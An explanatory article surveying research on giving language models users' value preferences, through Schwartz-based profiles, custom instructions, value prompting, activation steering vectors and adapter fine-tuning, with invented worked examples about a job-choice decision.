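# Can value preferences stored as text or vectors change a language model more than custom instructions do?

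## What is a value preference, and how can a model be given one?

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for advice as well as facts, and many requests for advice have no single right answer. Suppose a user has to choose between a permanent job with a pension at her current employer and a start-up that a friend wants her to join for half the pay and a share of the company. If she cares most about security, good advice probably starts with her savings and the odds that the start-up fails. If she cares most about running her own life, the same facts favor the start-up, and advice about pensions is irrelevant.

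Developers train most chatbots to answer in one general manner, so without further information both kinds of user get much the same reply. Such conflicts are not rare. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) sampled 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and found values in tension in 25% of the requests for personal advice.

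People usually give a model their preferences through a custom instruction, which is text that a user saves once and the product then adds to the model's context (everything the model reads before it replies) in every conversation. Researchers have also condensed people's values into profiles, turned them into numbers that act on a model's internal state, and trained them into the model. Testing whether any of these methods changes a model more than a custom instruction does requires some idea of what a value is.

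### Values, tastes and choices

"Keep it short" is a style preference rather than a value preference, because it affects how the advice reads but doesn't determine which job the advice favours.

Developers also collect many choices between answers by showing people two replies and asking which is better. Each choice records one judgement in one situation but not the reason for it. The user may have picked reply A because it backed the secure job, or because it had fewer bullet points. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preferences, which are often surface-level and tied to context, from values, which are the lasting priorities that explain why a person makes particular choices.

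A value preference, then, is a statement or measurement of how much someone prioritises one value over others. "Security matters more to me than independence" is one. It bears on the job offer, and also on a mortgage or a move abroad, which is what makes it attractive as a thing to store. (A demographic label is a poor substitute. Knowing a user's age, gender and party gives a guess about her values, and the guess assumes that people in a group are alike.)

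The idea of a value that carries over from one situation to another comes from psychology, and most research on values in language models borrows it from Shalom Schwartz.

### Schwartz's theory of basic values

*A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2003) lists six features of values on which most theorists agree: values are beliefs tied to feeling; they refer to desirable goals; they apply across situations; people use them as standards for judging actions and events; people rank them by importance; and the relative importance of the relevant values guides what someone does. The last feature matters most for advice. In Schwartz's example, going to church may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. Knowing that a person values tradition is not enough to tell whether she will go, because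 she may value self-direction or stimulation more.

In 1992, Schwartz published a set of ten basic values, derived from three things that every human group has to deal with: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social life, and the survival of the group. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divided the same range of values into nineteen.

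| Ten values | What the person is after | In the nineteen-value version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Unchanged |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Unchanged |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Unchanged |
| Power | Control over people and resources, status | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal; societal |
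| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking norms | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Keeping up cultural and religious customs | Tradition, with humility split off |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Caring; dependability |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance |

That makes seventeen, plus humility and a value called face (protecting one's public image), which falls between power and security.

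Dividing values more finely is useful for advice. Security in the ten-value version covers both a safe life for oneself and a stable society, which can predict different attitudes. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who valued societal security tended to think immigration had bad consequences, but valuing personal security did not predict this view. The user with the job offer is asking about her own safety, so a profile that recorded only "security" could mislead a model about her.

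The values form a circle, roughly in the order of the table's left column, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbours on the circle share a motive, so one action can serve both, as an adventurous holiday serves stimulation and hedonism. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict, because acting on one usually obstructs the other. Schwartz summarises these oppositions as two axes. One runs from openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and the other from self-enhancement (power, achievement) to self-transcendence (benevolence, universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. The choice between the secure post and the start-up lies mostly along the first axis.

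The borders between the values are drawn for convenience. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, compare the circle to a colour wheel, which one can divide into as many or as few colours as the purpose requires. The theory specifies the order of the values but not that they are equally spaced, so the value drawn directly opposite another may not be the one that conflicts with it most.

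The circle implies that no answer from a language model can express every value strongly at once. Poole and Jahanbakhsh rely on this when they adjust a model towards only one or two values at a time. They expect each adjustment to raise the neighbouring values and lower the opposed ones.

### From a questionnaire to a profile

Asking people directly to rate abstract values works badly with adolescents and people with little schooling, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which never mentions values. Each item describes someone in a sentence or two, such as "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her", and asks "How much like you is this person?" The current version has 57 items, three for each of the nineteen values, and a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six options express some likeness and two express unlikeness.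 Schwartz and Cieciuch say this is because people tend to think it desirable to care about values, which makes fine distinctions more useful at the upper end of the scale.

The PVQ is well tested, though some of its scales are more reliable than others. Across 49 cultural groups and 53,472 people, Schwartz and Cieciuch found that it measured fifteen of the nineteen values reliably in the vast majority of groups. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave it to 9,590 people in China and again found a circle that broadly matched the theory, with some values out of place. They also measured how closely the three items for each value agree, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and found 0.81 for protection of nature but only 0.47 for humility. A stored profile is therefore more reliable for some values than for others, and a model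 given only a list of scores doesn't receive that information.

Raw ratings need to be corrected because some people say that nearly everyone described in the questionnaire is like them, while others rarely say so. Schwartz argues that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so each value's importance should be measured relative to the person's other values. The simplest way is to centre the scores, which the psychologists Borg and Bardi describe as subtracting each person's average rating from that person's ratings. The centred score for value *v* is *c*ᵥ = *m*ᵥ − *m*, where *m*ᵥ is the average of the person's ratings on the items for *v* and *m* is the average over all items.

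Here is an invented example, with two users, Mara and Ben, and a questionnaire cut down to four values and twelve items.

| Value | Mara's ratings | Average | Centred | Ben's ratings | Average | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal security | 5, 4, 3 | 4.00 | −0.75 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | +1.25 |
| Self-direction (action) | 6, 6, 6 | 6.00 | +1.25 | 3, 2, 2 | 2.33 | −0.42 |
| Stimulation | 6, 5, 5 | 5.33 | +0.58 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | −1.08 |
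| Tradition | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | −1.08 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | +0.25 |
| All twelve items | | 4.75 | | | 2.75 | |

Mara and Ben both average 4 on personal security. That is lower than Mara's usual rating, because she rates almost everything highly, but it is Ben's highest score. A model given only the raw security scores would treat them alike and would be wrong about at least one of them.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh use fixed cut-offs to put such scores into words. A score above 1.0 becomes "strongly prioritizes", one between 0.5 and 1.0 becomes "moderately prioritizes", and one within 0.5 of zero becomes "near average". Two matching bands cover scores below −0.5. By these cut-offs, Mara strongly prioritises self-direction, moderately prioritises stimulation, and gives personal security a lower priority and tradition a much lower one. Ben strongly prioritises personal security, gives stimulation a much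 lower priority, and is near average on self-direction and tradition.

Centring removes the overall level of a person's ratings, so a centred profile can't show whether they care about all of these things or few of them. If Ben had marked every item one point higher, his centred profile would be the same.

### Four places to put a preference

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (thousands of them in a mid-sized model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the vectors using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. These intermediate results are called activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and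 repeats the process. A value preference can be given to the model as text, as extra vectors in front of the text, as an addition to the activations, or as a change to the weights.

The usual way to give a model a value preference is to write it as text. Custom instructions work this way, and so does a system prompt, the text that a developer puts before the conversation to set how the model should behave. A written value profile can include all nineteen values and their definitions, or only those of the user's values that bear on the question, a method known as targeted value prompting. For Ben's question about the start-up, a targeted profile might include personal security and stimulation but leave out the protection of nature. Text works with any model, and the user can read and correct it. But the model processes it along with everything else in the context, including later messages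 that may contradict it.

A user embedding is a short sequence of vectors that represents one user and goes before the word vectors of the prompt. It doesn't correspond to any words. Training sets its values, typically using replies that the user has accepted or rejected, and in the simplest version leaves the model's weights unchanged. An embedding can therefore capture patterns in the user's choices that she has never put into words, but she can't read it and correct a mistake as she could with a sentence.

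Activation steering changes the model's internal activations. Researchers compare the activations for text that expresses a value with those for text that does not, and find a direction that separates the two, called a value vector. While the model writes, they add this vector at chosen layers, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where *h* is the list of activations for one token at one layer, *v* is the value vector for that layer, and α is the steering strength, which multiplies the vector. For two values, they add two vectors. The weights never change, so the model is exactly as it was once they stop adding vectors. Because steering requires access to the inside of the model, most of the research uses open models, whose weights anyone can download, with about 7 to 9 billion parameters (essentially weights).

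The remaining option is to change the model's weights by further training, called fine-tuning. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers, one that people chose and one that they rejected, and makes the chosen kind more probable relative to the rejected kind. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). To instil a value, researchers use pairs in which the chosen answer expresses it. Retraining a whole model for each value or user would be expensive, so researchers usually freeze the original weights and train an adapter, which is a small set of additional weights. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16, the size Poole and Jahanbakhsh use, has about 131,000 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full grid. They train one adapter per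 value and load the ones needed for a user's profile.

A developer can combine these routes, for example by steering a model's activations and also describing the user's values in the prompt. The routes differ in where the value comes from. A model expresses a prompted value because of instructions in the prompt, and a trained value unasked, as a result of its training. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, tracing the values in a model's answers to its weights, to the prompt and its surroundings, and to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. A steering vector doesn't fit well into any of these categories, because it is outside the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, but acts on the activations that both of them shape.

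### What "beyond custom instructions" could mean

The fair comparison is with an ordinary custom instruction that states the same priority, since outperforming a model with no information about the user is much easier. Even then, changing a model "more" could mean at least four things, and a method may do one of them but not another.

The most obvious sense of changing a model "more" is a larger shift in the values its answers express, but the shift has to bring those answers closer to the user's own values. Kim and colleagues define steerability so that a model must express each requested value at about the requested strength, and overshooting counts as a failure. Mara's score for stimulation is only moderately above her average, so advice to sell her flat and put the money into the start-up would overstate how much she values it. A test of the shift's size therefore has to measure the pattern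 across values as well as the strength of any one.

A model's choices may not match what it writes about values. It might write warmly about stability for Ben and still rank the start-up first, or, when he asks it to shortlist vacancies, pick the same ones it would have picked for anybody. Psychologists have the same worry about people. Schwartz concedes that questionnaire answers might be lip service, but cites studies that link them to voting, consumer purchases, the choice of a medical specialty and other behaviour. We can't assume that this link holds for a language model, so we have to measure both what it writes about values and what it chooses.

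A shift should also last through a long conversation, a reworded question, an objection from the user, or an opposing instruction. Zhang and colleagues name two tendencies that make this doubtful. A model's answers to subjective questions vary from one run or wording to the next, which they call "swing", and this could make a lasting change look weaker than it is. Models also tend to drift back to the same stances despite corrections. This "rigidity" could undo a change that looked convincing in the first reply.

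The fourth test is that the change should not make the model less safe or its replies worse. The model should still refuse what it refused before, get its facts right, and give reasons that support its recommendation. Without this condition, the other tests are too easy to pass. For example, adding a value vector at high enough strength might make the model bring up security in every reply to Ben, whatever he asked about, and this could count as a success on a measure of the values expressed.

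## How far can text alone change the values in a model's answers?

Suppose Ben saves the sentence "I care more about security than about excitement" as a custom instruction in ChatGPT's settings. The model then reads it along with his questions in every new conversation. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) describes custom instructions as telling ChatGPT what it should know about a user and how she would like it to respond. Ben can edit his sentence at any time, but the change affects only later conversations, according to OpenAI's help page *Custom instructions for ChatGPT*. Developers who call the models from their own software don't have this setting, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT custom instructions* notes, so they write a system message instead. Researchers also use system messages to imitate custom instructions.

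The model usually receives the sentence along with other information about the user. Depending on the user's plan and region, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists custom instructions as another source. Users can also choose a tone, and the newsletter *OpenAI's Goblins* describes the settings as layers: a broad personality such as "Professional", then characteristics such as warmth that adjust it, then up to 1,500 characters of custom instructions. So when Ben asks about the start-up, the model may receive his sentence about security along with a saved memory of how much he enjoyed a paragliding course.

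### What a custom instruction cannot override

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, contains defaults that users and developers can override and root-level rules that they can't. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a university guide that links to a later version of the Spec (December 2025), ranks instructions from highest to lowest as root, system, developer, user. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb.

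A custom instruction presumably has the same priority as any other user instruction, because a user wrote it. If Ben's employer gave its staff a chatbot and told the chatbot not to discuss jobs elsewhere, his sentence about security wouldn't override that instruction.

These limits hardly matter for most value preferences. Probably no safety rule would stop a model from giving a pension more weight for Ben than for Mara, for example. The limits would matter if someone offered a value as a reason for the model to help with something dangerous.

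### What users ask for, and whether models comply

The custom instructions that people share online are mostly about how a model handles information. Clark, Shen and colleagues (*Epistemic Alignment*, 2025) collected 128 of them from four Reddit forums. They used GPT-4o to label which of ten challenges from the philosophy of knowledge each instruction addressed, such as how much a model should hedge, when to decline to answer, how many viewpoints to include and how to keep it from flattering the user. Two experts checked the labels and agreed closely. Of the instructions, 92.1% addressed at least one challenge and 80.3% addressed several.

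Many prompt writers assumed they had to switch off a bad default, with instructions such as "Skip disclaimers about your expertise level". Others told the model to act as an expert or invented settings, such as V=1 for a brief reply and V=3 for an in-depth discussion. People copied these prompts from others they trusted, without measurements of whether they worked.

Clark and colleagues then read what OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their models' behaviour and features. Both companies let users save lasting preferences in plain language. Neither offered separate controls for citation standards, uncertainty or the balance of viewpoints, or a way to check whether the model had applied a preference. Ben would have the same problem with a value. If the model recommended the permanent post, he couldn't tell whether his sentence about security had made any difference.

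The version of the Model Spec that they read also included a rule that models should not change their stance solely to agree with the user. A value preference is compatible with this rule as long as it affects only what it should. For example, Ben's concern for security can change which job the model recommends, but it shouldn't change the estimated odds that the start-up survives.

Clark, Bai and Mitra (2025), in *Offscript*, built an automated audit to test whether models follow such instructions. They took 115 custom instructions from Reddit and kept 65 after removing role-play requests and attempts to bypass safety measures. They gave each one to GPT-5 Chat as a system prompt. GPT-5 Mini then held conversations with GPT-5 Chat and flagged violations of the instruction for people to review.

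GPT-5 Mini flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions. (The abstract has 86.4% of conversations instead, which looks like a slip.) Both human reviewers saw a violation in only 22.2% of the flagged conversations, and at least one did in 48.1%. The reviewers' agreement with each other was only fair, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

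GPT-5 Mini was testing for failures and sometimes provoked them, so these numbers are not failure rates for ordinary use. For example, it got a "violation" of an instruction to use Australian spelling by asking GPT-5 Chat to reproduce American spellings word for word. The kinds of failure are more informative than the numbers. GPT-5 Chat often failed to follow elaborate instructions. One user wanted short answers to questions in parentheses and full answers to all others, and GPT-5 Chat sometimes answered both in full. When a new message contradicted the saved instruction, GPT-5 Chat consistently followed the message. For example, it wrote three paragraphs when asked to, although the user had set it to be concise.

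When a user's latest message conflicts with a saved instruction about length, the user probably wants the model to follow the message. This is less clear when the instruction is about values. If Ben comes home from a bad day at work and writes "talk me into the start-up", he may want the model to set aside his usual caution, or he may have saved the instruction for this kind of evening. *Offscript* doesn't show how models handle such cases, because its 65 instructions were about how information is presented and sourced.

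### Writing a profile from past judgements

A one-line custom instruction depends on the user knowing her priorities and writing them down. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead infer people's priorities from judgements they have already made, such as whether a comment is toxic, whether an action is moral, or which survey answer they agree with.

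The researchers split each person's ratings into two sets. A language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro in the best version) takes the first set and writes a short description of the values that might explain those ratings, with phrases such as "High tolerance for offensive language". A second model, the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, takes this description and a question from the second set, and predicts how the person answered. It isn't given the first set of ratings, so its only information about the person comes from the description. The researchers fine-tuned this second model on half of the people and tested it on the other half.

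For comparison, they trained other copies of Gemma 2 that received no information about the person, or her demographic details, or her earlier ratings themselves. They then measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions. The usable information in a description *D* is

*I*(*D*) = *H*(nothing) − *H*(*D*),

where *H* is the average of −log *p*, and *p* is the probability that the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. A lower *H* means better predictions. In an invented case, *H* might be 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with all the earlier ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The ratings are then worth 0.20 and the profile 0.15, so the profile keeps 75% of what the ratings had to offer.

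The real figure was above 70% in each of the four large datasets, which held between 37,000 and 731,000 ratings. The ratings themselves predicted best, generally followed by profiles and then demographics. Demographics added little except in OpinionQA, a set of US opinion surveys where political affiliation explains many of the answers. Profiles held more usable information than demographics in the other four datasets with demographic data, but not in OpinionQA. Profiles and demographics together usually did best of all.

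The quality of a profile depends on the model that writes it. When Gemma 2 models wrote the profiles instead of Gemini, predictions improved on three of the four large datasets but not on DICES, which is about toxicity in chatbot conversations.

Applying this result to advice raises two larger reservations. The second model predicts ratings and doesn't write answers. Sorensen and colleagues also trained it to use profiles, whereas a chatbot given the same text has usually had no such training. So the 70% measures what the profile contains, and an ordinary chatbot may use less of it.

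### Naming one value in the prompt

The simplest way to test how a model responds to value text without further training is to name a value in the prompt and look at the reply. Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, ran this test on a version of Wizard-Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter open model, without moral guardrails. They had the model continue 1,000 short dialogues. A generic prompt asked for "a short response", and a second prompt asked for a short response that aligned with a given value. They ran the second prompt for each of Schwartz's ten values.

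A separate classifier judged whether the text expressed the value before and after the model's reply. That gives four counts for each value: gains (the value was absent and appeared), retentions (it was there and stayed), losses (it was there and disappeared) and neutrals (it was absent and stayed absent). The score is

*S* = gains + retentions − losses − ½ × neutrals,

which they rescale so that 0 is the worst possible result on these dialogues and 1 is the best. For self-direction, the generic prompt produced 175 gains, 192 retentions, 118 losses and 515 neutrals, so *S* = −8.5. The worst possible score was −655 and the best 1,000, which puts −8.5 at 0.39 on the rescaled range. When the prompt named self-direction, gains rose to 550 and the rescaled score to 0.85.

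Averaged over all ten values, the score rose from 0.57 to 0.83. The values differed a good deal, and so did the classifier's accuracy on a separate test set:

| Value | Generic prompt | Value named | Change | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.39 | 0.85 | +0.46 | 0.52 |
| Hedonism | 0.50 | 0.86 | +0.36 | 0.71 |
| Security | 0.55 | 0.88 | +0.33 | 0.51 |
| Tradition | 0.54 | 0.83 | +0.29 | 0.73 |
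| Universalism | 0.81 | 0.93 | +0.12 | 0.58 |
| Conformity | 0.44 | 0.54 | +0.10 | 0.82 |

(Abbo and Belpaeme list universalism among the values that benefited more. Their own table gives it the second-smallest gain, perhaps because it was already at 0.81 without any help.)

The classifier chose between three labels and was right only about half the time on self-direction and security, so the gains in those two values are uncertain. Hedonism and tradition also rose clearly, and the classifier was better at recognising them, so the overall effect is probably real for this model. The effect is on how often a value appears, which is the least demanding kind of change.

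### Turning a value up and down

A useful method for a profile like Mara's, which gives stimulation moderate priority, has to convey how strongly a value is held. Kim and colleagues tested whether prompts can do this. In one version, they told the model to answer as a person who "strongly values", "slightly values", "slightly rejects" or "strongly rejects" something. In another, they gave the model short texts that expressed the value at about the intended strength. They tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, using 500 questions and 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's. Six were open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, and the other four were GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

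Scoring the answers was a problem in itself. When several language models rated the strength of a value in the same text directly, their scores disagreed about the sign (for or against the value) in 48% of cases. Kim and colleagues therefore used rankings. A judge model, Gemma 3, placed each answer in order among five reference texts whose strength they had already estimated, and did this three times with different reference texts. They assumed that text *i* ranks above text *j* with probability

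*e*^θᵢ / (*e*^θᵢ + *e*^θⱼ),

where θ is the strength of the value in each text. (The full formula, called the Plackett–Luce model, extends this to longer rankings.) They then found the θ for the answer that made the observed rankings most likely, and converted it to a scale from −10 to 10. Rankings reduced the disagreement about the sign to 29%, which is better but still a lot.

How far answers moved depended heavily on the model. Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 moved a long way in both directions, though Gemma 3's place in this group calls for some caution because it judged all the models' answers, including its own. GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Mistral 3.1 and gpt-oss moved moderately. Claude 4 and Phi-4 moved least, and stayed close to their usual answers on benevolence and universalism even when the prompt told them to reject these values strongly. The short texts produced shifts in the same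 order as the explicit labels, but the shifts were less extreme.

The effect also depended on the value. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, as Abbo and Belpaeme had found with a different model and a different measure. Hedonism rose when the prompt asked for more of it but was hard to lower. Security was already high in the models' ordinary answers, so it mostly moved down. If a model already gives cautious advice to everyone, Ben's instruction to put security first can't change much, and a small shift doesn't mean that the model failed to follow it. The effect of Mara's lower priority on security would be easier to see.

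Real profiles contain several values. With two similar values, the shifts roughly added up, so asking for twice as much of one as of the other gave about that ratio. When values were opposed, the models tended to favour one of them. With five values, the one marked "strongly values" largely determined the answer. The values marked for rejection usually became weaker without turning into their opposites. This would mean that Mara's top priority, self-direction, shapes the advice she gets and the rest of her profile counts for much less.

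A value profile is of little use if a model can follow only its top value, so conflicts between values deserve more testing than they have had. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests them with twelve pairs of opposed values from Schwartz's circle. Four of these pairs, such as power and universalism, set self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

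### Is a profile only a longer custom instruction?

A value profile is text in the model's context, so it presumably has no more authority than the user's other instructions. As with those instructions, a later message can contradict it, and its influence may fade over a long conversation. One could reasonably conclude that a value profile is just a longer custom instruction.

I think that is correct as a description of the mechanism, but two texts can use the same channel and contain very different amounts of information. In the experiment by Sorensen and colleagues, Gemma 2 received a person's demographic details or value profile as text before the question. Outside OpinionQA, the demographic details were nearly useless while the value profile was not, a difference the channel can't explain.

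Kim and colleagues tested value profiles without any fine-tuning. They used 5% of the OpinionQA data to build a profile for each of 22 demographic groups, then asked three open models to predict each group's most likely answer to other questions. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profile raised average accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% on Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% on Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% on GLM-4. The gain was much larger for some groupings, such as religion on Phi-4 (from 44.5% to 57.4%), but accuracy fell for others, such as region on Phi-4 (from 60.3% to 57.2%).

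Both studies compared profiles with demographics, though, and neither tested them against a custom instruction, which is normally a sentence the user has written about herself and might work much better than demographics. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into a few clusters and gave everyone in a cluster the same profile. Two shared profiles kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA, and eight did about as well as giving each person her own. If most of the benefit comes from picking the right one of eight types, Ben's single sentence might already be enough. The clusters kept much less on the other two large datasets, so this won't hold for every kind of judgement.

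Adding more words also has drawbacks. Listing nineteen values in a 1,500-character box leaves about 79 characters for each, barely enough to name the value, define it and give its priority. The elaborate instructions in *Offscript* were the ones that often failed, and the five-value prompts in VALUEFLOW left most of the influence with one value. These are reasons to try targeted value prompting, which also adapts to the question, unlike a sentence saved once.

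### What the words leave open

Another objection to value text, whether long or short, is that a word like "security" doesn't determine what the model should do. For Ben, it might mean a steady income, living near his parents, or never depending on a single employer. Wanting a steady income favours the permanent post, but wanting not to depend on one employer may not. The phrase "strongly prioritizes personal security" doesn't specify which he means.

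Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, call for aligning AI systems and institutions with "thick models of value". Values cards are one attempt to collect values in a richer form. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) record people's values on cards and connect the cards in what they call a moral graph. Each connection records which of two cards people considered wiser and in what context, whereas a list of scores omits the context. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed the cards and said they came away with a better idea of what mattered to them.

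That is good evidence that people can recognise their values in a carefully prepared text. It doesn't show whether a model would give Ben better advice with his card in its context than with his one sentence. The moral graph also has a different purpose, since it combines many people's values into a target for a shared model.

If the underspecification claim were right and value text left nearly everything open, nobody could predict from a profile how a model would apply it. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by showing Gemini a question, two profiles and the two sets of answer probabilities that the profiles had produced, and asking it to match them. One question was whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The model gave "immoral" a probability of 94% with a profile that put the collective good first, and "moral" 92% with one that stressed individual liberty. Gemini matched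 profiles to probabilities correctly in 80% to 96% of cases, depending on the dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

So the text does constrain the answer, at least in this test. The test was fairly easy, because the researchers used the profiles whose predictions differed most. They also wrote each profile from ratings on one task and applied it to more questions of the same kind. A profile of what someone finds offensive can be precise about offensive comments without helping a model answer a question about a mortgage.

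Even within one task, the profiles lost up to 30% of the information in the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues point out that several values could explain the same ratings, in which case the model that writes the profile may pick one arbitrarily. Showing the model the person's actual choices instead of a summary could avoid this, but chat models seem to be worse at using such examples than the base models they are made from.

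### Why chat models are hard to steer with examples

Developers first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict text, which gives a pretrained model, and then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which is called instruction tuning. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of three open models, Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), Qwen3 (14 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each version had to predict the next answer from a description of the task and some examples, often one person's earlier answers.

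Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what the tuning had trained the models to do. On eight datasets that test general ability, instruction tuning lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons and raised it in 8. The tuned models could evidently still learn from examples, but they had trouble with tasks where the examples had to override the answers they would otherwise have given.

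The tuned models often lost little accuracy, but they were far too confident. On individual answers to the World Values Survey, Gemma 3's accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, while its average value of −log *p*, the same measure of error as before, rose from 1.50 to 4.10. If the logarithms are natural, the pretrained model typically gave about 22% probability to the answer the person had chosen, and the tuned model gave it less than 2%. One user's history will not change the predictions of such a confident model much.

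Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes. Instruction tuning may give models expectations that examples can't easily override, it may involve too many tasks with a single right answer, or developers may have fitted their models to particular benchmarks.

The result applies more directly to examples than to statements of value. A sentence such as "security matters more to me than excitement" is an instruction, and the tuning improves instruction following. The result also doesn't show that a pretrained model would serve Ben better. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, says that pretrained models are better at steering but less usable, because they follow instructions poorly.

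His group's alternative, Spectrum Tuning, starts from the pretrained model and trains it on more than 40 sources of varied human judgements and other data with many valid answers. On multiple-choice tasks that the training had not covered, the new models matched the pretrained ones on accuracy in ten comparisons, beat them in three and lost in two. On −log *p*, they did better in fourteen of fifteen. But Spectrum Tuning changes the weights, so only someone who can retrain the model can use it, and no custom instructions will have the same effect.

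## How is a value turned into a vector, and what does adding it do?

Ben can write his custom instruction about security in one sentence, but building a vector for that value usually takes a few hundred pieces of text, none of which has to be about Ben. The vector represents security in general, as one particular model processes it. Ben's own priorities matter only when someone decides whether to add the vector to his conversations and how strongly.

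### Averaging and subtracting

The simplest recipe, contrastive activation addition, takes the difference between two averages. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, used it to make vectors for 50 behaviours, from pirate talk to agreeableness. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that asked for it and five that asked for the opposite or for something neutral, and combined every prompt with 20 questions. They ran the resulting 200 examples through Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and recorded the activations at layer 15 of 32. The vector is

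*v* = *a*₊ − *a*₋,

where *a*₊ is the average activation over the examples that show the behaviour and *a*₋ is the average over the others. For every token the model writes, they then add the vector at the same layer, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, with α as the steering strength. The later layers work with the changed numbers, which changes the probabilities for the next token.

In Llama 3.1 8B an activation has 4,096 numbers. Here is an invented example with three:

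| Text | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| She kept the permanent job for its guaranteed pay | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| He bought insurance before his trip | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| *Average, security* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| She left the permanent job despite its guaranteed pay | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| He skipped insurance before his trip | −1 | 4 | 1 |
| *Average, no security* | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| ***v* (the difference)** | 3 | −1 | 0 |

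Suppose the model is answering Ben, and its activation for the current token is (1, 2, 1). Steering with a strength of 0.5 changes the activation to (2.5, 1.5, 1), which is closer to the average activation for texts about security.

The third number rises when a text is about money. It is 0 in the vector because the two texts in each pair have the same topic. If the texts without security had been about friendship, with a third number of 0, the vector would have been (3, −1, 2), and adding it would have pushed Ben's answers towards money as well as security.

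Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*. They asked GPT-4o for sentences that promoted security and sentences that opposed it. Words such as "online", "digital" and "financial" were common only in the first set, and the two sets shared just 3 of their 25 most frequent words. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each positive sentence to express the opposite value while keeping everything else as similar as possible. The sets then shared 17 of their 25 most frequent words, and the vectors made from them steered the model better. Three people checked 200 of the texts and judged between 95% and 99% of them suitable.

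A vector is hard to read directly, but one can check which words it makes more likely. In Llama 3 8B, Jin and colleagues' hedonism vector promotes "indulge" and "treats", and their achievement vector promotes "perseverance". The security vector promotes "diligence" and "security", but also "Installing", which may come from the computing sense of "security". The self-direction vector promotes "independence" along with several fragments of code.

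### Which layer, and how strongly?

Most researchers steer the model's middle layers. The usual explanation is that early layers process local features of the text and late layers prepare the next word, so a general idea such as security is easiest to change in between. Jin and colleagues train a classifier at each layer to tell the two sets of texts apart. They steer the layers where it is right more than 90% of the time, except the last five, where steering made the text less fluent. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to choose a single layer. This was layer 15 for the difference-in-means vectors on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

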